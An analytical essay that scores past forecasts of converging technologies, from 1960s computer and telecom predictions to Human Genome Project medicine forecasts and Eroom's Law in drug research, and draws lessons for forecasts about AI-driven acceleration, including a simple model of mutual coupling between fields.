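# How well past forecasts of converging technologies held up, and what this means for AI

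## What a convergence forecast claims and how to check one

A convergence forecast is a prediction that separate fields of technology will combine and that progress in each will speed up the others. Officials, engineers and consultants have made such forecasts since the 1960s, first about computers and telephone networks, later about the human genome and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The best-known one came in a 2002 study for the U.S. National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, which linked nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, a group since known as NBIC.

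People are again forecasting that technologies will converge, now with artificial intelligence among the fields or at the centre of them. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) lists eight fields that are maturing at once: AI, advanced computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence, quantum technology and new forms of energy. Some economists go further. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones, and argue that this could greatly speed up technologies outside AI as well. The mathematician I. J. Good had a similar idea in the mid-1960s, when he wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines". People also made very large claims for earlier groups of fields, and enough time has passed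 to see how those turned out.

### Four claims in one

One definition from the NBIC years packs a whole forecast into a few lines. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, wrote of rapid advances in several technologies, of growing connections between them, of cross-fertilisation "as the advances in one area speed progress in others", and of people who end up "healthier, wealthier, and wiser". That is four claims:

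- Each field advances. A prediction about one measurable quantity in one field, such as the cost of reading a genome, is a component forecast.
- People use the fields together, in one laboratory or one product.
- Progress in one field changes the rate of progress in another. This effect is coupling.
- Society gains.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A price series can show whether a field advanced, and a list of products can show whether people combined it with another field. Neither helps test for coupling, which requires knowing how fast one field would have advanced if the other had not.

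Forecasters often fail to distinguish one-way coupling, in which one field speeds up another without being sped up in return, from mutual acceleration, in which each field raises the other's growth rate. Computer chips are a fair example of mutual acceleration, since better chips run better chip-design tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this loop as a forerunner of AI systems that improve AI. Spohrer and Engelbart's phrase about one area speeding others could describe either form, but they also compared convergence to co-evolution, a "cooperative arms race" between two systems, which is mutual.

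A modest claim about convergence can easily become a strong one. The Forum's 2025 summary describes eight fields combining to create value that no single innovation could deliver, which is a claim about joint use and benefit. Business Day's *Drink deeply of this tech cocktail* (2025), a newspaper account of the same report, describes change coming through the "mutual acceleration" of the fields, meaning that they speed each other up.

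Drug research shows that some claims in a convergence forecast can hold while others fail. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites figures for how much the field's tools improved. The number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's shape with X-rays came to take at least a thousand times less labour than it had fifty years before. Drug companies also combined these tools, as a convergence forecaster would have hoped. They used sequencing to help pick target proteins, automated screening to test the chemists' molecules against those proteins, and protein structures to guide improvements to the molecules.

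Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug roughly doubled every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a nearly hundredfold rise. Candidate drugs were also more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes the same trend as a roughly hundredfold fall in new US drug approvals per billion dollars of research. So the fields advanced and researchers combined them, but drug discovery as a whole did not speed up, and the public got fewer new medicines for each research dollar.

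Scannell and Bosley's explanation is about the quality of the tests. Researchers test a large pool of candidate drugs, nearly all useless, in the laboratory, then in animals, then in people. A test that passes half of the good candidates and a twentieth of the bad makes the ratio of good to bad among the survivors ten times higher, and these factors multiply from one test to the next. Putting ten times as many molecules through the same tests does not change that ratio. In their model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and what happens in patients can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the speed of testing.

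They suspect that the tests in use became worse predictors over the decades, because a very good test leads to good drugs and is then no longer needed. They label this a hypothesis. If they are right, the supply of good tests is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because it does not speed up when the others do.

Costs might have risen even faster without the new tools. Scannell and Bosley allow that either strong pressures in the other direction outweighed real gains or many of the gains were illusory. The coupling was missing only in the second case. Either way, anyone who forecast that these tools would make drug discovery faster and cheaper was wrong. *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, a recent article on AI in the field, still describes an industry that has not become faster or cheaper in proportion to the improvement in its computers.

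### A model with two fields

A little algebra shows how strong coupling has to be before it matters. Suppose that field A would grow at a rate a by its own efforts, and that each percentage point of growth in field B adds b points to A's growth. Field B has its own rate c, and gets d points from each point of A's growth:

A's rate = a + b × (B's rate)

B's rate = c + d × (A's rate)

Putting the second line into the first and collecting terms gives

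A's rate = (a + bc) / (1 − bd)

The top of the fraction is what A would get from one-way coupling alone. Everything the loop adds is in the bottom. Let both fields grow at 4% a year on their own:

| Coupling | b | d | bd | A's growth per year | Years for A to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 17.7 |
| One-way | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 14.2 |
| Mutual, weak | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.3% | 13.3 |
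| Mutual, middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8% | 9.0 |
| Mutual, strong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 20% | 3.8 |

In the weak mutual case, A's 5% adds 1.25 points to B, and a quarter of that, 0.31 points, comes back to A. The next trip round the loop adds another 0.02. In total, the loop adds a third of a percentage point to A, which would be very hard to detect in real data. With strong links, each trip adds 64% as much as the one before, so the gains accumulate.

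A field can benefit greatly from another without much of a feedback loop between them. The loop's strength depends on the product bd, so it is weak if either effect is weak. If B pushes A hard (b = 0.8) but A barely helps B (d = 0.1), the product is 0.08, and the loop adds about 9% to what A would have gained from the one-way push.

A steady coupling also gives a steady growth rate. Growth speeds up while the link is forming and then settles at the new rate, so the 20% in the last row would still be 20% in thirty years. The rate keeps rising only if the links keep getting stronger or bd reaches 1, where the formula breaks down and no steady rate exists. Forecasters who predict ever-faster progress are assuming one of these conditions, usually without saying so.

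Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, built a fuller version for hundreds of patent fields. In their model, a field's long-run growth is a term specific to that field plus a weighted sum of the growth of the fields it draws on. In their example with two technologies, research effort grows by 2% a year in one and 5% in the other. If the technologies are separate, they grow at those same rates. If each takes half its knowledge from the other, they grow at 2.75% and 4.25%.

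In their model, a stronger link speeds up the slow field and slows down the fast one. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so a field that depends more on its neighbour depends less on itself. In the simple model above, each link adds to a field's progress without reducing the weight of anything else. Which model is closer to the truth probably varies by field. Even in theory, then, "the fields will become more connected" and "every field will speed up" are separate predictions.

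In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to AI that improves AI. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another, and multiply the links around the loop. They then add the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. Growth accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and dies out if it is below 1.

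That last conclusion looks more pessimistic than the table, where a product well below 1 still gives healthy growth forever. This is because Cunningham and colleagues hold researchers and computing power fixed, while the table adds a and c again every year, which in practice means that somebody keeps spending more on research. They roughly estimate that today's AI loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

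*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states, "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." A forecast that says only that four fields will advance one another therefore does not yet predict how fast they will do so.

### How to score a forecast

The model also shows why a growth rate alone cannot confirm a convergence forecast. Field A grows at 5% in the one-way case. It would grow at 5% with no coupling at all if a government simply paid for more research and raised a from 4% to 5%. So the scoring has to go beyond whether a number came true, and the same five questions apply to every forecast from the 1960s onward:

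1. Did the forecaster give a date, and words precise enough to check?
2. Did the thing happen?
3. How early or late was it?
4. Did it come about by the route in the forecast? The route is the way a result came about, which may differ from the way the forecaster said it would.
5. How does the outcome compare with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme or technology in question?

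People most often skip the question of whether an outcome came about by the predicted route. Suppose someone predicts that sensors in the bloodstream will cut deaths from heart disease by a third within twenty years, and deaths do fall by a third, but because of cheap pills and less smoking. The number was right, but it is no evidence that sensor technology and medicine sped each other up.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of both checkable and vague forecasts. In 1972, a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean access for thousands, millions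 or billions of people, and these were reached in quite different decades, so it is impossible to say how late the data store was.

A missing date is even worse, because an undated forecast can never be late. *Technology Convergence* (2026), the World Economic Forum's sequel to its 2025 report, warns in its preface that "Convergent innovation does not unfold on a predictable schedule." That may well be right. The preface gives the example of the electric car, which appeared in the late nineteenth century and then stalled for decades because it lacked good batteries and any network to build, charge and repair it. But the warning gives a reader in 2036 little to check the Forum's forecasts against.

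Forecasters also tend not to say how sure they are. Open Philanthropy points out that getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each 90%.

Checking a forecast also requires a baseline, the result expected from a simple method such as extending the old trend. "Healthier" and "wealthier" are weak predictions by this standard. Spohrer and Engelbart themselves reported that American life expectancy had risen from 70 to 77 in thirty years and that median family income had doubled in twenty, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. Both would very likely have kept rising without NBIC. The way examples are selected can also weaken the evidence. The Forum's 2025 team narrowed 238 subcomponents of technology to 23 combinations, choosing ones that already had established applications and recent breakthroughs. That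 is a reasonable way to find promising examples, but it doesn't show how often combinations fail.

If a forecaster gives each of the four claims a 70% chance and the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the claims tend to succeed or fail together, the figure is higher, but it can never pass 70%. Readers mostly find a forecast more convincing when it has more parts, because it tells a fuller story, even though adding parts cannot raise the chance that the whole forecast holds. When one part comes true, usually a predicted fall in price, it is tempting to credit the whole forecast. Scoring each part separately avoids this mistake, because cheap sequencing then counts as a success only for the forecast about sequencing.

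The best time to settle a forecast's terms is before the result is known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the questions that divide them, and keep scorecards that push them to honour the bets. The older forecasters made no such arrangements. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found no sign that anyone connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had gone back to check them. Anyone scoring those forecasts now must interpret their wording already knowing the outcome, which makes it easy to be too kind or too harsh. If two fair readings of a prediction lead to different verdicts, the scorer should report both.

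## Forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the merging of computing and telecommunications

An early use of "convergence" in economic history was narrower than in later forecasts. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963) used "technological convergence" to describe industries that made different products but came to share the same production processes.

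Guns, sewing machines and bicycles are very different products, but the factories that made them all had to cut, drill and grind metal parts very precisely, and they bought the machines for this from specialist firms. If a toolmaker built a faster milling machine for a gun factory, it could sell the same machine to a sewing-machine factory, whose complaints might lead to the next improvement. Because toolmakers learned from all their customers, each industry benefited from solutions to the others' problems without having to deal with them directly.

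Two fields can speed each other up without working together, provided that they share a process and a supplier. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's ideas to information and communications technology (ICT), where the microchip is the obvious counterpart of the machine tool. Telephone networks carried speech as a continuous electrical wave, while computers worked on digits. Once engineers turned speech into digits too, a telephone exchange became a kind of computer, and a better chip was useful in both industries. Sales to either industry helped pay for the next chip.

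### Forecasts of a computer network

Forecasters anticipated some of this. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. These included "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, perhaps by satellite, laser or "light pipes".

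The Japanese government's forecasts had dates. Since 1971 it has asked large panels of experts, about every five years, when particular advances will arrive. The organisers use the Delphi method: they send out the same questionnaire at least twice and show people the group's earlier answers before they reply again, so opinions tend to move towards the middle. The median answer becomes the forecast. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, lists what the experts expected of networks:

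| Survey | Forecast | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Worldwide real-time network for travel and hotel bookings (large hotels only) | 1980 |
| 1971 | Direct access to databanks overseas | 1987 |
| 1982 | Data network linking Japan to almost every country | 1994 |
| 1992 | Worldwide ISDN, a digital telephone service for voice and data | 2004 |
| 1992 | Searching an electronic library of text, pictures and film | 2005 |

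Yokoo counts services through a network as a success, since people now book travel, shop and exchange information on the internet, though no survey used the word "internet". The panels that assessed the surveys did not check the dates, because it was often hard to say in which year something had happened. For example, the databank forecast was about right if "feasible" meant feasible for a business, since Japanese companies could query foreign databases over telephone lines by the 1980s. If it meant feasible for most households, which had to wait for the web in the mid-1990s, the forecast would be nearly a decade too early.

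The ISDN forecast failed, and the assessors attributed this to the arrival of an alternative technology. ISDN was the telephone companies' plan for the merger, in which their network would carry data as well as calls. Instead, the internet grew up as a data network and later took over much of the voice traffic too. The experts had correctly forecast what people would do with networked computers, but not which network they would use. Assessors blamed alternative technologies for failed forecasts more often in ICT and electronics, and especially in communications, than in other fields.

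### Why these two fields merged

Shared digital chips are one reason, and their falling cost is another. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gives the most weight to falling cost. The trend towards better and cheaper computing and communication equipment was already visible in 1967, and it continued. Albright also describes a loop, an example of the mutual acceleration discussed above, in which cheaper equipment lowers the cost of innovation, so more people can learn and contribute, and their work keeps the trend going.

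Engineers could also find out in days whether a new modem worked, without a clinical trial, and if a product failed the loss was mostly financial. Drug developers had to put candidate drugs through slow tests that better chemistry did not improve. The reasons the Japanese assessors gave for failure fit this contrast. Technical difficulty accounted for more than 75% of the unrealised topics in medicine and health care. In energy, transport and construction, cost was a major obstacle as well. The assessors blamed a social problem in one case, the disposal of high-level nuclear waste.

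None of this measures how strongly computing and telecommunications sped each other up. Purchases by computer makers alone might have funded much of the fall in chip prices, and there is no way to observe how the 1970s would have gone without digital telephones. The case for mutual acceleration is that the mechanism is plausible and both fields advanced very quickly.

### How often the forecasts came true

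Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1, "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized", to 5, "What were they thinking?" About 45% had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

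*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the forecasts with the best and worst grades. The four best included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

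Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, that they meant only that each item had a good chance, but finds evidence against it in the same chapter. There, Kahn and Wiener give a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. If the first list was more likely than the second, each item on the first list had to have a probability above 83%.

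The economist John Kay concluded from the same book that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the one area where they would have expected too little. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends, but in 1967 many trends looked sustained, and the hard part was knowing which would last another thirty years.

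In larger samples, too, forecasts based on trends have been more accurate than those based on opinion. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the study's data did not show a reason.

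A forecast counted as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives a much higher figure. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement they felt competent to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those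 about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. In 2025 Kott and Perconti repeated the claim of "76% or better" for NATO's defence college.

### What changes when the rules change

Estimates of how often long-range technology forecasts come true include 14%, 45% and 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

Kott and Perconti's rule was generous. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any developed country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, no matter how early this happened or whether any army had adopted the system. One statement predicted that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, would be available, but satellites had carried such sensors since the 1970s. Others predicted no change, for example that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s.

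On a second measure, the two authors counted 89% of the statements as correct because they pointed to research that had advanced and was still active. That test is lenient, since a prediction of fusion power could have passed it in almost any decade since the 1950s. On a stricter count from their figures, 59 of the 81 statements, or 73%, scored above one half.

Some of their choices put the forecasters at a disadvantage. They removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned hedged guesses into firm predictions. The scientists also gave their verdicts two years before the deadline.

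The success rate of the Japanese surveys depends largely on how partly realised topics are counted. Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true, fully or in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the split between fully and partly realised topics as of roughly twenty years after each survey. The last column below gives a partly realised topic half a point.

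| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The fifth survey's success rate is 68%, 39% or 10%, depending on whether partial successes count fully, half or not at all. The 10% figure is too harsh, since the surveys looked thirty years ahead and some topics were not yet due. Yokoo also found that the share of fully realised topics rises over time, while the share that failed stays at about 30%. Many of the partial successes were therefore probably just late.

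Experts repeatedly forecast some advances too early. In every survey they expected a way to stop cancers from spreading, and each time they moved the date back. They were also sometimes much too cautious. In the sixth survey they expected the cloning of livestock from body cells by 2015, but scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, shortly after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which hides the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

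The assessors later reassessed the surveys of the 1990s more carefully. For the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), they looked for published evidence behind each apparent success and sent questionnaires to experts about topics they could not settle objectively.

Strict scoring rules can also mislead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written at the request of Open Philanthropy, applied the 30% timing rule to 435 forecasts from 16 well-known documents. Mullins could check 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 of them (37.5%) succeeded, somewhat below the 45% that Albright found for the book's list of innovations. Only 16% of the forecasts succeeded in a 1964 study at RAND, the American research organisation.

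But the rule treats every forecast as a guess about when something will first happen. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1975 forecast of the set of antennas that Earth stations would use to communicate with deep space in 1985. The description was accurate, but it had been accurate since 1972, so the forecast was scored as 13 years off. Another group predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but this forecast also counted as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early.

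Vague wording does not always help the forecaster. The RAND forecasters predicted a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team assumed that they must be misreading the prediction. The RAND study was among those that needed the most interpretation, yet it had one of the lowest scores.

It is also hard to separate a method's accuracy from that of the people who used it. In Mullins's data, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the gap may reflect one group in 1964 as much as experts in general. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no difference in success between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than twenty.

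Accuracy scores also leave out many forecasts. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to check. In an earlier and larger project for the US Defense Department, analysts verified 1,055 out of 2,092, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kott and Perconti add that studies like theirs ignore technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could therefore score 100% and still miss the most important technologies.

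The finding that computing forecasts did better than others looks more solid than any of the overall percentages. It appears in Albright's grades, Fye and colleagues' data, and Kott and Perconti's scores, under three different scoring rules. In the Japanese surveys, ICT did especially well when assessors counted only full successes, so lenient marking of partial successes cannot explain its advantage. Health and the environment scored well only when partial successes were included, and transport and energy did badly. Computing may still have been easier to forecast because its trend was so plain, in which case a good record there is weak evidence of skill at forecasting anything else.

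A forecast that joins computing to another field comes true only if both halves do. At Albright's success rates of 80% for computing and at most 50% for the other field, the chance of both is at most 40% if they are independent, and at most 50% even if they tend to succeed together.

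## Genome forecasts of 1999 to 2001 and their results

The forecasts that came out of the Human Genome Project covered both medicine and DNA sequencing, which means reading the chemical letters that make up genes. The project was an international effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA. The US government launched its part in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005 at a cost of $3 billion. The best-known forecaster was Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) from 1993 to 2008.

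In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, aged 23, has high cholesterol and smokes a pack a day. He gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests and turns down ten more, for diseases that nobody can yet prevent. A week later he learns that his genes give him 2.5 times the usual risk of heart disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes and plans yearly colon examinations from the age of 45, and John gives up smoking.

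Over the next two years Collins made a longer list of dated forecasts. *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010), a set of slides for science writers, gave his expectations for 2010, 2020 and 2030. In 2021 the trade magazine GEN asked specialists how his forecasts were holding up, including one for 2040. The table combines the main forecasts.

| Due | Prediction | Result by 2026 |
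|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Predictive tests for a dozen conditions, and ways to reduce the risk of several | True |
| 2010 | A US ban on genetic discrimination | True in 2008, for health insurance and jobs |
| 2010 | Many family doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | Doubtful |
| 2010 | Gene therapy works for a few conditions | Late: first US approvals for inherited diseases in 2017 and 2019 |
| 2020 | Doctors check a patient's genes before prescribing many drugs | Still rare in 2021 |
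| 2020 | Cancer treatment matches each tumour's molecular "fingerprint" | Partly true: routine in some cancers |
| 2020 | Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases | Mostly not |
| 2030 | A complete genome for under $1,000 | Early: 2014 or 2019, depending on who counts |
| 2030 | An average life span of 90 | Very unlikely: about 79 in the US |
| 2040 | Gene therapies or gene-based drugs for most diseases | Not yet due |

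Predictions that a laboratory, a company or Congress could fulfil alone came true on time or early, while those that needed thousands of doctors to treat patients differently came true late or have not yet come true.

Drug choice is a good example. John gets his tailored prescription in 2010. Esensten's *At HMS, Genome Chief Predicts Genetic Future* reported that Collins told an audience at Harvard Medical School in February 2001 that wanting a patient's genotype (the relevant gene variants) before prescribing was "not far off". The slides gave the date as 2020. In 2021, Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, which runs such a programme, told GEN that this kind of testing was still relatively rare in the United States and elsewhere.

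### The price of a genome

GEN dates the $1,000 genome to 2014, when Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines, claimed to have reached it. That would be sixteen years earlier than forecast. But *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the costs that NHGRI recorded at the laboratories it funds. The cost per genome there fell from $95 million in September 2001 to about $4,000 in January 2014, and first fell below $1,000 in November 2019, eleven years earlier than forecast.

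Sellers' prices often differ from laboratories' recorded costs. In *A genome story*, Collins put the cost of a genome in 2010 at $9,500, but the records of his former institute showed about $31,000. The same caution applies to the current prices listed by Biocompare, a guide to laboratory products, which are $200 per genome on Illumina's newest machines and $80 on those of a rival, Ultima Genomics.

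Collins's date of 2030 for the $1,000 genome was reasonable for the technology of the time. From 2001 to late 2007, the recorded cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 20 months, a pace that would have brought it to $1,000 in about 2028. Then laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell more than 900-fold in four years. Collins had already revised the forecast by 2003, describing the $1,000 genome in *Genomics* as a goal for the next decade (Collins, 2003).

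Some of the later savings came from the chip industry. Ultima's finance chief told Biocompare that the largest part came from replacing the usual glass-like reaction chambers with silicon wafers, which chipmakers produce very cheaply. The coupling is one-way because sequencing companies buy too few wafers to change the pace of chip-making.

Cheap sequencing sped up the search for genes. The search for the cystic fibrosis gene took several laboratories years of work and an estimated $50 million before it ended in 1989. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, judged that a good graduate student could by then find the gene in a few days. The forecast would have been a great success if it had been only about research.

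### Why cheap sequencing did not make medicine cheap

The first obstacle was the number of genes involved in common diseases. Around 2000, researchers expected diabetes to involve "five to ten" genes, perhaps more, according to *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian). *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025) describes the first big British test of such hopes, in which more than 50 research groups compared healthy people with patients who had one of seven common diseases. In 2007 they reported 24 places in the genome where a variant raised the risk, but the effects were so small that the groups saw little use for them in predicting who would fall ill. Later studies have linked each of several common diseases to hundreds of variants.

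Researchers need very large samples to find variants with weak effects on disease. A scan covers about a million places in the genome, so to avoid false alarms researchers accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tries. If 30% of the copies of a gene in healthy people are of a risky type, and that type doubles the odds of disease, researchers need roughly 350 patients and 350 healthy people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it raises the odds by only 10%, they need about 20,000 of each. Cheaper sequencing makes larger studies affordable, but the additional variants they find are mostly those with the least effect on any one patient's risk.

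Some geneticists hoped that rarer variants would have larger effects. A British project launched in 2010 looked for such variants but, according to Sturdy, found none with a large effect on the traits it studied.

Combining many weak variants into one score helps predict disease, though often not by enough to change what a doctor does. *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives breast cancer figures from a large European database. The average woman's lifetime risk was 5.1%, compared with 12% for women with the highest 5% of scores and 2.4% for those in the lowest quarter. The gap is fivefold, but 12% is too low to justify preventive surgery and 2.4% is too high to stop screening. For heart disease, doctors already know a patient's cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, and adding the DNA score moved perhaps 2–3% of people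 into a different risk group.

Even a strong variant can be hard to interpret. Collins had described one example in 1999, hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. One small change in one gene causes most cases, and drawing blood regularly prevents the damage, so the disease looked ideal for mass testing. But some carriers have no detectable signs while others suffer severe organ damage, and the test could not distinguish between them.

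In other cases the laboratory finds a change in an important gene but cannot tell whether it is harmful. GEN cites a study in which a significant number of women with such results in the BRCA genes, which affect breast cancer risk, had both breasts removed, apparently because their surgeons took the uncertain results to be dangerous.

Next, trials have to show that using the information makes patients better off. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) lists several with disappointing results. Choosing the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by genotype showed no benefit, and a randomised trial of cancer drugs chosen by tumour sequencing found no advantage over conventional treatment. The paper also cites a review of 18 studies in which telling people their genetic risks did not change their behaviour, which suggests that John's results may not help him stop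 smoking. It adds that smoking itself multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 100, a risk John already knew about.

Cheaper sequencing does little to reduce the high cost of drug trials. Sequencing 100,000 people costs $50 million at $500 each. It would have cost more than $9 trillion in 2001, so the fall in price made such studies possible. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts research and development at more than $3.5 billion per new drug, so even free sequencing for a study of this size would save less than 1.5%.

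Doctors also have to know what to do with a result. In 1999 Collins warned that most family doctors had never had an hour of formal teaching in genetics, and welcomed a new national coalition to train them. The coalition closed in 2013 for lack of money. Laura Hercher, who directs research in human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN in 2021 that "we remain well short of the goal". The United States then had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists.

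Finally, the tests and treatments have to be paid for. American insurers did not always cover the tests that match drugs to a patient's genes, even though these had become fairly cheap. The treatments are often very expensive. Sturdy notes that for new drugs against cancer and rare diseases, Britain's National Health Service has substantially raised its usual limit on what it will pay for a given benefit.

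Results are better for rare diseases. When one faulty gene causes an illness, its effect is large, and sequencing a child and both parents may be enough to find it. A British study that Sturdy describes found a diagnosis for about 40% of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders. Most of the diagnosed children still have no treatment, but a diagnosis ends their families' years of searching and can lead to other help.

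Weak variants can be useful for drug discovery too. One of Collins's slides lists as a misconception the idea that a gene with a modest effect on risk makes a poor drug target. A variant may change a protein's activity only slightly, while a drug can block the protein completely. For example, large genome scans linked common variants near a gene called BCL11A to the amount of fetal haemoglobin in adults' blood, and Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that US regulators approved in 2023, edits the switch for that gene. Joyner and Paneth answer that such scans had not filled companies' drug pipelines. The cholesterol drugs they cite, which block a protein called PCSK9, came from studying rare families.

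### New drugs per dollar

If genomics had made drug discovery cheaper overall, companies should be getting more new drugs for each dollar of research. The earlier decline, a halving about every nine years, has a name, Eroom's Law. This is Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Jack Scannell and colleagues coined the term in 2012, and an interviewer for Decoding Bio, a newsletter, later went back over the four causes they had named:

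- New drugs must beat good old ones that have become cheap, as if every new song had to be better than the Beatles.
- Regulators became more cautious.
- Companies tended to throw money at problems.
- Researchers put too much faith in basic science and in testing huge numbers of molecules.

Much of the hope for genomics rested on that kind of faith in basic science. Genomics also did not address the first two causes, because knowing more genes does not change the quality of existing drugs or the caution of regulators.

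The decline has at least slowed since 2010. According to Molecule's profile of Scannell, a follow-up article from 2020 cautiously reported an upturn. Figures in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) show that the US drug regulator's main centre has approved an average of 38 novel drugs a year since 2007, and about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025. Had the old trend continued, a research dollar in 2025 would have bought only about a third as many new drugs as in 2010.

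*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* covers the finances of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It describes a recent stabilisation but also a high failure rate in late-stage trials, and concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

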